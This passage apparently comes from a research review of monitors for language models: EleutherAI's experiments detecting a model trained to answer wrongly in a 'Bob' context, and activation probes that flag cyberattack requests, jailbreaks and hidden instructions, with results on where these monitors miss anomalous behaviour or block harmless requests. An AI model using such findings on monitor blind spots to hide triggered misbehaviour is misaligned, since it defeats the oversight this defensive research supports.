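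| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

For each model, at least one detector was nearly perfect on arithmetic. On the other tasks, the Llama results are close to chance. For three of these tasks (hemispheres, sentence implication and science questions), Llama never learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was no anomalous behaviour to detect. Llama's averages in the first table include these three tasks, so they understate the detectors' performance.

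A fairer comparison uses the five tasks that both models had learned and for which the paper gives both figures: addition, subtraction, multiplication, populations and sentiment. On these, LOF on activations averages 0.93 with Mistral and 0.80 with Llama. Most of the gap comes from populations, where LOF scores 0.987 with Mistral and 0.581 with Llama.

The science questions had a separate problem: more than 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so the test prompts differed from the trusted ones in a way unrelated to Bob. The population questions had a similar imbalance, yet detection worked well on Mistral, so an imbalance doesn't always prevent detection.

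High scores also need careful interpretation, because these detectors seem to respond to the context more than to a faulty answer. Mistral failed to learn Bob's behaviour on modular addition, but the best detector still scored 0.999 on that task. It must have responded to the kind of name, since the model's behaviour hardly differed. On Mistral, quantum entropy scored 0.926 even on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, compared with 0.964 where they disagree. Responding to the context would be useful if the context reliably predicted bad behaviour, but a harmless new context could raise just as many alarms.

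### The distance between the two contexts

One quantity explains much of this variation. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts at one layer, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all of them together, the separation is:

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

The trace $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance. If the averages are 2 units apart and the total variance is 400, $S$ is 0.01. Johnston and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector never did well when $S$ was below 0.01 and rarely did badly when $S$ was above 0.1, with science questions the main exception.

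In a second update, EleutherAI reports that the separation was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. Llama also changed its answers less between Alice and Bob, partly because it was less confident and leaned towards the true answer even for Bob. But it still behaved clearly differently in the two contexts on populations and sentiment, and the detectors mostly missed the difference.

Computing $S$ requires examples of Bob, which a designer looking for an unknown anomaly doesn't have. The model's outputs are a poor substitute, since the best output measure the researchers tried accounted for only 21% of the variation in separation. In the update, they concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and said they were giving the work a lower priority.

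Bai and colleagues found detection easier in larger models, but here it was harder in the more capable model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the tasks also differ.

### Why effects didn't beat activations

Attribution was sometimes much better than activations. On sentence implication with Mistral, LOF scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. On sentiment with Llama, it scored 0.741 with probe shift and 0.488 with activations. But on sentiment with Mistral, attribution scored 0.432 and activations 0.658. Nothing in the trusted examples shows which to use.

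Activations and attribution carry partly different information. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis and LOF detectors on activations had a correlation of 0.97, while the correlation between Mahalanobis on activations and LOF on attribution was 0.60. In the first update, however, combining the two kinds of feature did worse on average than using activations alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.871. Joining the two lists of features gave 0.850, and averaging their scores gave 0.843. On sentence implication, joining the lists lowered the AUROC to 0.468, although attribution alone had reached 0.908.

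The choice of components may be part of the problem. The attribution detectors changed only attention heads, so they couldn't directly measure a connection between two late feed-forward layers that played a large part in the switch on several tasks. EleutherAI's researchers found this connection by swapping activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts, which required known Bob prompts.

The group also tried its detectors on adversarial images. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer, with a standard image classifier, but did no better than chance with a classifier trained to resist such attacks. Attribution did slightly better than chance on the robust classifier. A possible reason is that fooling a robust network requires making the image's features look more like those of the wrong class, which leaves fewer anomalies to detect. The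 researchers didn't test attacks aimed at the detectors themselves.

### Probes for a known kind of harm

Much of the recent work on language models has the narrower goal of detecting one category of input. Researchers train a probe, here a small supervised detector, on activations from labelled prompts, for instance requests for help with a cyberattack and harmless requests. The probe should detect a request for malware even if the model has seen thousands like it. It should not respond to a bizarre request unrelated to hacking, but Bai and colleagues' filter should, because it measures distance from normal requests.

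The natural baseline for a probe is an input-level text classifier, and the fairest comparison trains both on the same data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this with XSTest, a set in which both harmful and harmless prompts contain alarming words. Probes on four models scored between 0.878 and 0.931 AUROC, while the best classifier based on words or prompt length scored 0.728. On OR-Bench, whose prompts other authors wrote using a different method, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier to 0.640. The activations therefore held information beyond simple word counts, but much of the probes' advantage disappeared under the shift. A stronger text classifier might have reduced that advantage further.

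*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested the effect of distribution shift more broadly, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. One reason may be that the probe learned the style of the datasets instead of the signs of an attack, since a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy. Results also varied between models. When one dataset of attacks on AI agents was left out of training, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of those attacks and the probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

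Even under this stricter test, the probe often did better than existing text classifiers. At a threshold where it flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, it caught 59.5% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. LlamaGuard, a text-based safety model, caught 28.9% and flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. LlamaGuard did better on plainly harmful requests, its speciality, catching 97.4% compared with the probe's 64.7%. The classifiers had different training data, so these figures don't show how much reading activations helps.

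### Accuracy against larger language models, and cost

A general-purpose language model with suitable instructions can also act as the text classifier. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, then tested the probes on six other datasets, most of them written by people. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, with about a millionth of the computation. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. As few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting noticeably improved the probes.

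Using the protected model's activations saves so much computation because the model computes them anyway. Someone without access to them would have to run a second, open model alongside the protected one, as Fomin suggests, which would require extra computation.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with instructed Gemini models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The table gives some of the error rates as percentages. The weighted error covers all nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

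| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 20.65 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 11.37 | 55.41 | 41.76 | 3.71 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 47.56 | 6.18 |

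The averaged probe failed on long prompts because a short harmful request barely changes the average. If 50 tokens score 10 and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1, the average is still about −0.999. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Taking a maximum creates the same problem here as it did with layers, since one odd passage can cause a false alarm. A linear probe that took the maximum of a running average missed only 1.73% of long attacks but flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts.

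The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. The cheapest way to improve on it was to pass only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work with Gemini.

### Harmless requests on the same subject

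A probe with a good AUROC on broad test sets can still fail to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones about the same subject. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests this with 70 pairs of similarly phrased requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. At the threshold chosen on broader data, the probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

A probe can fail in this way even if it ranks every pair correctly. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 5 and 4 in one pair, and 3 and 2 in another. A threshold of 3 catches both harmful requests but also blocks the harmless one that scored 4. The probes trained on XSTest had a milder form of this problem, flagging 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. McKenzie and colleagues' probe likewise rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes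 until they removed the word "emergency".

Passing uncertain cases to a larger model can correct some of these mistakes, but not when the probe confidently gives a harmful request a low score. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that a designer has to decide in advance which concepts to monitor and may overlook some. Measuring distance from normal requests avoids that choice, but it was less accurate than the probe in the one direct comparison here. Fomin tested both on datasets left out of training and found that a Mahalanobis-distance baseline was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than the trained probe, with the widest gap for instructions hidden in emails and documents.
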